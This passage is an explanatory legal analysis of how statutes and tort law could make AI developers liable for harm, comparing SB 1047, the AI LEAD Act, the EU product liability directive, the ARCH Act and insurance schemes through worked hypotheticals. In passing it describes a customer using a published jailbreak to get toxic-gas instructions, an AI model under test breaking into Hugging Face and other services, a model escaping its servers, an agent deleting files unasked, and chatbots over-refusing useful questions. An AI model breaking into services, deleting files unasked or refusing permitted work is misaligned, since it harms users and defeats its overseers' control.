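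A second bill from the same day, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would require outside checks on a narrower subject. AI developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An auditor could check these figures against hardware logs, which is much closer to ordinary accounting than estimating the chance of an epidemic is. But the developer would still have to assign each job to a category, and an experiment that made a model both safer and more capable could count as either risk reduction or research and development.

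## How does a statute make developers pay for harm caused by fault or defect?

A developer that breaks a duty to report, evaluate or hire an auditor may have to pay the state, but those duties don't compensate the people its model has hurt. Those people must seek compensation through tort law, the rules on wrongful injury that judges have mostly made case by case. Lawfare notes that tort law already applies to frontier developers, because everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A liability clause therefore changes existing rules.

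In a negligence case, the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable person, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. To decide whether there was a breach, American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so a developer that skipped a cheap and effective filter looks careless. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are linked closely enough for the breach to be a "proximate cause". A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks that link unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

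Product liability concerns the product more than the seller's conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law recognizes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, as well as unsafe designs and missing warnings.

AI complicates both kinds of claim. Courts developed product liability for physical goods, and they disagree about whether it covers software. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* among the first suits over foundation models. In 2025 the judge let product claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The developer also holds most of the evidence, such as test results and the reasons for releasing the model. Other people often act between the release and the injury, and the model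 may do something nobody expected. A California State Assembly committee warned in its analysis of AB 316 that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability to such systems. The bill became law in 2025 and prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim.

### A duty of care in a statute

Suppose a garden supply shop licenses a frontier model and offers it to customers as a shopping assistant. A customer gets past the model's safeguards with a jailbreak that researchers published two months earlier, and the assistant explains how to make a toxic gas. He releases the gas in the hallway of his apartment building, and a neighbor suffers lung damage that costs her $1 million. The customer is plainly liable but has no money.

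In an ordinary negligence suit, the neighbor's best evidence against the developer is that it had two months to block a known trick and did not. The developer would answer that the customer could have found the instructions elsewhere, and that his crime, not its filter, was the proximate cause of the harm. Her case against the shop is weaker because the shop could not see inside the model and had little reason to test it on chemistry.

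California's vetoed SB 1047 would have written a duty of care into statute. A late amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. This shifted the standard from the result to the developer's effort, which courts have long experience of judging. Under the earlier wording, a developer might have taken every sensible precaution and still been unable to promise that its model was safe.

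The final text from the California Legislature lists four considerations that are "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

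A company that followed a weak protocol would do well on only the second factor, so a court could still find it careless. Comparing the company with other developers helps a plaintiff less if the whole industry is lax, but because the list is not conclusive, a court could find that every developer had been careless.

The bill also banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and this ban did not mention care. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed a serious danger could therefore satisfy the duty of care and still break the ban.

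The bill would not help the neighbor directly, because its duty concerned critical harms such as mass casualties and only the attorney general could sue under it. The attorney general could seek "monetary damages", but the text did not specify whose losses these would cover or who would receive the money. The bill preserved all existing remedies, so the neighbor could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the four considerations as a guide to what careful developers do.

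The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organization, proposed a broader clause in its 2024 model act. According to thezvi's commentary, *RTFB*, the liability section gave developers a duty of care, let both private plaintiffs and officials sue, and made defendants jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had released the model as open source or that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable. The section also imposed strict liability, with an exception for "bona fide error". A plaintiff need not prove a breach of the duty of care if strict liability covers the same harm, so a drafter who wants both should specify which harms fall under each. Thezvi broadly supports the act but suspects that this section goes too far. In a press release for a revised version, the Center for AI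 Policy (2025) still promised "a standard of care", but exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

### Is the product the model or its advice?

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, declares that a frontier AI model "is a 'product'" under state product liability law, even if the developer supplies it as an online service. The bill defines "frontier" unusually broadly. A model must be able to work in two domains of thought, as in the institute's bill on catastrophic harm, but the harm it could cause when operating without meaningful human control need only be a single death or severe psychological harm. Most general-purpose chatbots with access to tools would meet that test. The developer need only control such a model, and does not need to have carried out a large training run.

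The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is broader still. In the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a product is any "artificial intelligence system", meaning software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations or decisions using any "algorithmic or computational methods". That includes a route planner and probably a spreadsheet that scores loan applications. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

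The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a product as any movable item, including software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

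The directive's hardest problem in the neighbor's case is that a chatbot's output is text. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, the European Union treats AI providers as manufacturers but also states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2021, in the case of a reader who was injured after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The developer would compare its model's answer to that column. The neighbor would reply that she is complaining about the safeguards, which are software that failed when it ran. Her argument is better because a newspaper has no mechanism for refusing a reader's request, but courts may not accept it. The model products bill avoids the dispute with a clause that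 treats harmful outputs as "the product of the model".

### Three definitions of a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn after release. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. One recital weakens the neighbor's case because it describes foreseeable use as lawful and readily predictable behavior, which would exclude making a poison gas. Under another, an outsider's act, such as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The neighbor's lawyers would rely on the second recital, since a jailbreak resembles a security flaw.

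Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff can win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". A defective-condition claim expressly covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which helps the neighbor because the jailbreak was public. The developer is liable on such a claim even if it took all possible care. The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer cannot argue that a dangerous ability was never part of its design.

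The Act is unclear about which claims require proof that a safer design was possible. Where the requirement applies, the plaintiff must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. A rival's model that resisted the same jailbreak would be strong evidence of such an alternative. (In Europe, the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.) The Act applies the requirement to claims that a bad design made a product "unreasonably dangerous", and cites subsection (a)(1) as the source of those claims. But subsection (a)(1) is about careless design, and the words "unreasonably dangerous" appear in (a)(4), which does not mention alternatives. A plaintiff would therefore sue under (a)(4) to avoid the requirement, and the developer would argue that Congress cannot have meant to make it so easy to avoid.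 The drafters could remove the ambiguity by citing both subsections, or by citing only one and matching its wording.

The model products bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects and adds 17 considerations in three groups: whether people could control the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and whether it tested the model properly before release. One consideration is whether safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking", which is almost exactly the neighbor's complaint. Many of the others concern the developer's conduct and not the condition of the model, which may be safe without testing or dangerous despite thorough testing. Defining a defect partly by conduct makes the claim resemble negligence and gives the developer's lawyers a reason to present evidence of how hard the developer tried.

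### Getting the evidence

The neighbor may have a transcript of the customer's conversation, but she cannot tell from it what the developer's staff knew about the jailbreak. Under Article 9 of the directive, a plaintiff who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may also require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which helps the plaintiff if the developer would otherwise hand over ten million lines of logs.

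The plaintiff must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier:

| What the plaintiff establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
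| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most important for AI, because the recitals name machine learning as a source of complexity and do not require the plaintiff to explain how the system works. But "likely" has no numerical threshold, so the courts of 27 countries may apply it differently.

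American courts already make each side hand over relevant documents, so the American drafters had less need for a disclosure rule. But a plaintiff can't obtain documents that don't exist, so the model products bill requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after deployment. If a developer cannot produce them, a court may draw an adverse inference against it. Under this rule, a developer that released a model in January 2027 could delete the original test results in January 2033, even if customers were still using the model and it injured someone in 2034. SB 1047 handled long-lived models better by requiring developers to keep test records for as long as a model was available, plus five years.

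The AI LEAD Act does not require anyone to keep records. In careless-design cases, it lets a court infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This inference would help a customer whose files an AI agent deleted without being asked. It would help the neighbor less, because gas attacks do not ordinarily result from defective software.

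Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model's behavior resembles a human's crime or intentional tort, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A shop employee who told a customer how to make poison gas might well be liable, so the neighbor could try to use this rule. The article also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer that finds a weakness in its model creates a document that a plaintiff can use, and it can avoid this by not looking. The adverse inference in the model products bill partly addresses this problem, because missing test results can also count against the developer. However, a court "may" draw that inference but isn't required to, so a developer might still take the risk of testing less.

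### Defenses, and the companies in between

The developer might argue that its model was safe on release and that the jailbreak came later. The directive generally allows this defense, but not where the defect results from software, or a lack of safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could have updated it during the two months. A developer that has published the weights cannot make anyone install an update, so its defense is more likely to succeed.

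The directive also protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict or remove this defense. The defense fails if the jailbreak had already been published. If the jailbreak were new, the parties would argue over whether the defect was that particular jailbreak, which nobody may have known about, or the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks in general, which everyone knew about. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. If the shop had built its assistant on such a model, the neighbor could sue only the shop.

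Under the directive, the shop is probably a manufacturer because it presents the assistant as its own, while the developer is the manufacturer of a defective component. Each could owe the neighbor the full amount. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, requires a court to dismiss the shop from the case at the shop's request if the developer is a party and can pay, and if the shop did not substantially modify or intentionally misuse the model. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the shop takes the developer's place in the case.

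In its findings, the model products bill criticizes developers for using contracts to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test a model. The bill voids clauses that require those businesses to indemnify the developer, but it also makes deployers jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that their conduct was a proximate cause. If that phrase determines only whether a deployer is liable, a deployer that contributed slightly to a $1 million loss could owe all of it when the developer cannot pay. If the phrase also limits the amount to the deployer's share of the harm, the liability is not really joint.

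The same problem is clearer in the AI LEAD Act. The Act makes defendants "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which combines two opposite rules. The customer also counts as a deployer, because the definition includes anyone who uses the system. If a jury attributes 70 percent of the harm to him and 30 percent to the developer, the neighbor can collect the full $1 million from the developer under ordinary joint and several liability, but only $300,000 if each defendant pays for its own portion.

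If the developer's business customer changed the model, a large enough change could shift responsibility away from the developer. The model products bill requires the developer to prove that the change was unforeseeable and the proximate cause of the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning does not qualify under the bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, a substantial modification protects the developer from strict liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm.

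The table sets out the neighbor's claim against the developer under each text.

| Text | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must show | Where the claim is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The neighbor | Careless safeguards that caused the injury | The customer's crime may break the causal link |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The attorney general | A breach of the bill, such as a failure to take reasonable care against critical harm | One injury is not a critical harm |
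| Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act | The neighbor or officials | Harm for which the developer is responsible, apparently without proof of fault | The exception for "bona fide error" |
| Model products bill | The neighbor | A defect that was a proximate cause | The customer's crime, because the bill leaves proximate cause to state law |
| AI LEAD Act | The neighbor, or a federal or state attorney general | Careless design with a reasonable alternative, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | The customer's misuse, or a limit to the developer's "portion" |
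| EU directive | The neighbor | Less safety than the public may expect, with help from presumptions | "Information" is not a product, and criminal use may not be foreseeable |

Of these texts, the directive deals most clearly with crimes committed by a customer. Article 13 bars courts from reducing liability on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The model products bill could take the same approach by adding that "reasonably foreseeable misuse by another person does not prevent a defect from being a proximate cause".

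### The European directive on fault

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to govern claims based on fault. It contained rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. If a plaintiff showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output.

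In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. It formally did so later that year. Several governments and technology companies thought the directive unnecessary once the AI Act and the new product rules were in place, while a study for the European Parliament had recommended turning it into a broader regulation covering other software. The Commission was also trying to reduce the number of digital rules.

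The withdrawal matters most for losses that the product directive does not cover. Under that directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work at all. They cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss. If the gas also forced a bakery on the ground floor to close for a week, the bakery would have to prove fault under national law, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given.

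The AI LEAD Act covers financial harm. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and it defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. But the clause that creates the right to sue names only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a business such as a bakery might suffer a harm the Act recognizes and still be unable to sue under it.

### When a broken safety duty proves fault

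Suppose the developer had promised in its frontier AI framework to test each new model for help with chemical weapons, but skipped the test for this one. That breaches SB 53. A drafter can choose how much the breach should count in the neighbor's lawsuit:

| Effect of the breach | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| It settles the issue | The product "shall be deemed defective" | AI LEAD Act |
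| It shifts the burden of proof | Defectiveness "shall be presumed", subject to rebuttal | EU directive |
| It counts as evidence | "Relevant but not conclusive" | SB 1047, on following the safety protocol |
| It has no effect | "A violation of this Act is not admissible to prove negligence or defect" | Invented example |

If the statute doesn't specify whether a breach counts as negligence, the answer depends on the state. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, or as strong evidence of it, if the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm to this kind of person. The developer would argue that SB 53 is about catastrophes affecting more than 50 people, not an injury to one neighbor. The neighbor would answer that the skipped test would have revealed the same weakness however many people were hurt. A judge could reasonably agree with either.

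The stronger wordings apply less often than they seem to. Under the AI LEAD Act, a breach counts if the "covered product" does not comply with a product safety statute, and the directive also refers to the product's noncompliance. Neither text clearly covers a missing test or a late incident report, because these are failures by the developer. The directive's recitals do mention a product that lacks the logging features the law requires. A drafter who wants evaluation duties to count should write "if the developer or the product does not comply".

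Breaches of reporting duties raise an additional problem, because a late report cannot have caused the injury it describes. Failure to report an earlier incident, however, could have contributed to the injury. If the developer had concealed a similar gas attack in March, the neighbor injured in June could argue that a report would have led officials to warn the public or demand a fix. Both steps are speculative, so the concealment is more useful as evidence that the developer knew of the danger than as evidence of what caused the injury.

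A drafter may still want to keep the reports out of court, as the 2022 cyber reporting law does, so that developers write them frankly. But a rule that made all violations inadmissible would also protect a developer that filed no report. A narrower clause could make a report inadmissible against the developer that submitted it on time, but still allow evidence of the underlying facts and of any failure to report.

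### Predictable rules and affordable claims

Developers can fairly complain that liability would be hard to predict. The 17 considerations in the model products bill are not exhaustive or weighted, and even following the state of the art "shall not by itself preclude" a finding of defect. The AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, although a company cannot improve the design of a model it has already withdrawn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* identifies this retroactive reach as a possible problem of fairness and due process.

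The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects to private enforcement more generally, arguing that lawyers who can make money by enforcing regulations do not necessarily act in the public interest. It is concerned about suits for fixed statutory penalties, where nobody may have been harmed. This is a strong argument against letting private lawyers sue over a late safety report, but a much weaker one against letting someone who was injured sue, since she has to prove a real injury and can recover only her losses.

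The Institute for Law & AI argues the opposite, that liability adjusts automatically to the size of the risk because developers pay when plaintiffs suffer actual injuries. Legislators then do not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. But this works only if injured people can afford to sue. If the neighbor's lawyer takes a third of a $1 million award and spends $400,000 on experts to examine the model, the lawyer loses about $67,000 even after winning. A developer could then ignore most injuries of this size, however strict its duty of care. The AI LEAD Act lets a successful plaintiff seek attorney fees and litigation costs, while the European presumptions reduce how much the experts have to prove.

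Clear evidence rules can therefore help both sides more than adding detail to the standard of care. If the statute specifies which records to keep and for how long, a developer can comply exactly, and a plaintiff who receives those records needs fewer experts. A drafter worried about weak claims could limit the presumptions to death and physical injury, so that plaintiffs with purely financial losses would have to prove fault in the ordinary way. Even evidence rules that strongly favor plaintiffs would do little about the most serious dangers, because a lawsuit begins only after someone is harmed and a developer can pay no more than it has. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, concludes for related reasons that regulation before release is also necessary.

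## How do strict liability and liability shields work as statutory text?

Strict liability, unlike negligence, requires a developer to pay for the harm its model causes no matter how careful the developer was. A liability shield can protect even a careless developer, usually in return for publishing a safety plan or passing an outside assessment.

### The common-law test for dangerous activities

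American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. If rubble from a dynamite blast hits a passer-by, the blasting company must pay even if it took every precaution. Judges draw the test from the Restatements, summaries of American case law published by the American Law Institute. The Second Restatement lists six factors:

- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk
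- how likely it is that any harm will be great
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

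The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), AI may be an even better example than dynamite of a risk that care cannot remove, because dynamite causes harm within predictable limits, while a model can act in ways nobody intended despite all available precautions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites the incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face and at least three other services. But Porcaro also says the test had few safeguards, which makes the incident better evidence of carelessness than of an unavoidable risk.

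Ramakrishnan identifies two obstacles. First, frontier development is becoming more common as more companies learn to do it. An activity can also be common when few companies do it if nearly everyone uses the result, as with electricity transmission. Second, courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun dealer is not strictly liable for a murder committed by a customer, and a developer whose customer uses a model to make a weapon looks more like the dealer than the blaster. The doctrine fits better if a model escapes from the developer's own servers and disables a hospital. But as Porcaro concedes, courts have traditionally applied it to physical harm, not to stolen data.

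A court would therefore probably reject strict liability for misuse but might accept it for some escapes. A legislature can go further than the common law by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

### The model bill, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute included such a declaration in its AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), published in July 2026. Section 5(a) declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law". Section 5(b) makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Deaths count as catastrophic harm only if there are at least 100.

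The declaration has no such threshold, and section 8 preserves every other claim under state law. The only person injured in an incident could therefore bring an ordinary common-law claim, cite section 5(a), and argue that the legislature has already decided that strict liability applies. The drafters probably did not intend this. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Adding "for the purposes of this Act" to the declaration would make the text match the summary.

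Victims do not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they must still prove that the model caused the harm. If a terrorist used the model, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. The common law does not clearly settle whether a stranger's deliberate act ends strict liability, and the bill does not address the question. A drafter could extend section 5(b) to harm "inflicted by a person who misuses the model".

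Section 4(b) bars the defense that the model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". California's AB 316 already bars the autonomy defense in ordinary lawsuits. Section 4(b) seems unnecessary under strict liability, where unexpected behavior is no defense anyway, but it conflicts with the bill's rule on open weights. A developer that publishes weights is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, so it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The victims would call that a barred defense, and the developer would answer that they have to prove foreseeability. The developer is probably right, which would leave section 4(b) with little effect in open-weight cases.

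The open-weight rule is also milder than the general rule in section 5(b), which has no foreseeability test and no time limit. This is odd because a developer can fix or withdraw a dangerous model only if it has kept the weights private.

Frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of a model that someone else fine-tuned or distilled to make the harmful one, even if the developer did not consent. Suppose a foreign company breaks a lab's terms of service by training its own model on the lab's outputs, and that model causes a catastrophe. The lab is in the chain unless its contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause. If the drafters want to spare labs whose models are copied without authorization, they need to add an exception, perhaps for labs that took reasonable steps to prevent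 the copying.

Nobody outside the chain is liable under the Act. Section 6 exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, among others, unless they are frontier developers in the chain or under common control with one. The exemption leaves other law in place, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence claim. The institute's companion bill on product liability, by Tsalidis, extends to deployers, unlike the Act.

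The clause that lets victims sue is badly worded. It gives a right of action to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but the bill's definition of that harm includes the death of at least 100 people, which no individual can suffer. The clause also omits the families of the dead. A judge would probably let families sue, individually or as a class, because otherwise the Act would achieve almost nothing. Safer wording would give the right to "any person injured by an event that constitutes catastrophic harm, and the survivors of any person killed".

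Victims have six years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. A family knows immediately that a relative has died in an epidemic, but investigators may take seven years to establish that a model helped design the virus. Under a literal reading, the deadline would have passed by then. Starting the six years when the family could reasonably have discovered "the injury and the model's role in it" would prevent this.

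### Who pays for 150 deaths?

Suppose a lab called Alder publishes a model's weights on 1 March 2028. In March 2030, a second frontier developer, Birch, improves the model's chemistry skills and publishes its own version. A small software firm builds a laboratory assistant on Birch's version. On 1 March 2032, criminals use the assistant to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Courts value the families' losses at $10 million per death, or $1.5 billion in total, and the criminals have no money.

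If the families prove that the model caused the deaths and that such misuse was foreseeable, they can collect the full amount from either Alder or Birch. The software firm owes nothing under the Act. Whichever developer pays can seek contribution from the other. The court considers how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities contributed to the harm, how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each developer's actions were to the harm. Birch acted later and improved the relevant skill, but Alder built most of the model. Suppose the court assigns 60 percent to Alder and 40 percent to Birch.

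| Situation | Alder pays | Birch pays | Families receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $900 million | $600 million | $1.5 billion |
| Alder is insolvent, with $300 million left for the families | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| The same, but Birch has never carried out a large training run | $300 million | Nothing | $300 million |

Joint liability moves the risk of Alder's insolvency from the families to Birch, which pays twice its share. This gives developers a reason to check the finances of any lab whose model they build on. But joint liability protects the families only if a second company in the chain is a frontier developer. In the last row, Birch is a startup that only fine-tunes other companies' models, so the Act exempts it and each family receives a fifth of its loss.

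The bill does not specify how several solvent developers should divide an insolvent one's share. Suppose the shares were 60 percent for Alder, 30 for Birch and 10 for a third developer, Cedar, and Birch paid the $1.2 billion that Alder could not. Cedar would offer $150 million, a tenth of the total loss. Birch would demand $300 million, a quarter of what it paid, because Cedar bears a quarter of the solvent companies' combined responsibility. The phrase "proportionate causal contribution" favors Cedar. A sentence requiring the court to reallocate an insolvent developer's share among the others would favor Birch and spread the loss more evenly.

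If the attack came in March 2034, Birch's release would still be within the five years, but Alder's would not. Alder would argue that its liability had ended. The families would reply that section 5(b) has no time limit, that the chain expressly includes developers of base models and those who release weights, and that the five-year rule therefore adds a basis for liability without limiting the others. Courts usually prefer the specific rule, which favors Alder, and the institute's summary also describes liability as lasting five years. A drafter could settle the question by writing that a developer is liable for released weights "only" under the open-weight rule.

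### Pricing a risk that courts cannot judge

The best argument for strict liability is that a court does not have to decide how safe a model should have been. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI policy, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. A developer that must pay for every catastrophe it causes has to estimate the danger itself, using information that no judge has, and loses money if its estimate is too low.

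In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer should have taken, and that some failures come from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted similar reasoning in 2014, when it held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is right that victims could make this argument. But a jury would then have to make the same uncertain comparison of benefits and risks as an assessor applying the FRONTIER Act's test, whereas strict liability requires no such comparison.

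Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that developers cannot charge for all the good their models do, so a developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses information on medicine doses will make its chatbot refuse too many useful questions. Weil would subsidize beneficial development in response, but Ramakrishnan points out that even a generously subsidized developer would gain by refusing each risky question. This objection is strongest against strict liability for every injury. The ARCH Act's high threshold reduces the problem, although its twelve-month count could still make the developer of a very popular medical chatbot liable for many separate errors.

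Insolvency is a harder problem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs:

- a basic one for $10 million, which leaves a 1 percent chance of the disaster
- an advanced one for $50 million, which leaves 0.5 percent
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which leaves 0.1 percent

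The table adds the cost of each program to the expected loss. The last column is for a law that requires $40 billion of insurance, caps liability at that amount, and lets the insurer charge a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Program | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if the advanced program counts as reasonable care | Developer's cost under strict liability with insurance |
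|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $410 million |
| Advanced | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Comprehensive | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $240 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability alone the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Negligence does better because the advanced program would protect the developer from paying any damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programs, but the figures support this only for the advanced one. The comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will not choose it under either rule unless insurance is compulsory.

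### Insurance and caps on the nuclear pattern

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. In the version presented in a talk and summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would address uninsurable risks. Insurers would have to estimate the same uncertain probabilities as a jury, but before the disaster and with their own money at stake.

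The ARCH Act has no insurance requirement and, read literally, prohibits liability insurance. Section 7 voids "any contractual provision requiring a person other than a frontier AI developer to indemnify" such a developer for liability under the Act. The drafters were targeting contracts that push liability onto small customers, but a liability insurance policy also requires someone else to indemnify the developer. A court would probably uphold the policy in light of the bill's findings about business customers. Still, an insurer facing a $10 billion claim would have a strong incentive to argue that its policy is void. The drafters could prevent this dispute by adding "other than an insurer under a policy of insurance".

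Nuclear power offers a model for combining strict liability, insurance and a cap on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large American nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays into a shared pool, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these layers provide more than $15 billion, which is also the limit on liability, and Congress decides whether to provide more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports a similar approach for a narrow group of AI catastrophes, with developer liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive". Exclusive means that victims can claim only from the developer, so its suppliers and customers do not all have to insure the same risk.

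Suppose a law required each of six frontier developers to carry $1 billion of insurance and to contribute up to $2 billion after another developer's catastrophe. In the nerve agent case, Alder's insurer would pay $1 billion and the other five developers $100 million each, so the families would be paid in full even though Alder is insolvent. If 5,000 people died, the scheme would cover only $11 billion (22%) of their families' $50 billion in losses. The cap makes the risk insurable by leaving losses above it to the victims or the taxpayer.

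A pool of six labs is also much weaker than one of more than 90 reactors, because one disaster could seriously damage the whole industry's finances. But each lab would have a large stake in its rivals' safety and a reason to press for inspections.

### From affirmative defense to relevant evidence

California's SB 813 began as a liability shield for developers. Under the March 2025 version, certification by an approved private body at the time of an injury was "an affirmative defense to liability" for personal injury or property damage. This meant that a defendant who proved the certification would win even if the plaintiff's other claims were true. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

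The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity." It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The defense attached to the model, so it protected everyone who used it. Deployers also had a reason not to look for problems, since what they learned might help prove intent. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards.

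The author agreed to replace the defense with a "rebuttable presumption of due care" that protected only developers. A plaintiff could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This made the presumption very weak, because a plaintiff in a negligence case must already present evidence of carelessness, and once she did so the presumption could disappear. If the bill had required "clear and convincing evidence" to rebut the presumption, many careless developers would have won. The Senate Appropriations Committee held this version in May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

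The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 has no liability shield. The enacted text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" as the relevant evidence, whatever the audit's result. A plaintiff could therefore use an unfavorable audit against the developer, and the developer could use a favorable one in its defense.

The table shows how each wording would affect a plaintiff who proves that a fault in a developer's certified or audited model injured her, and that the developer carelessly ignored reports of the fault. It also includes the ARCH Act and Illinois bill SB 3444.

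| Wording | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
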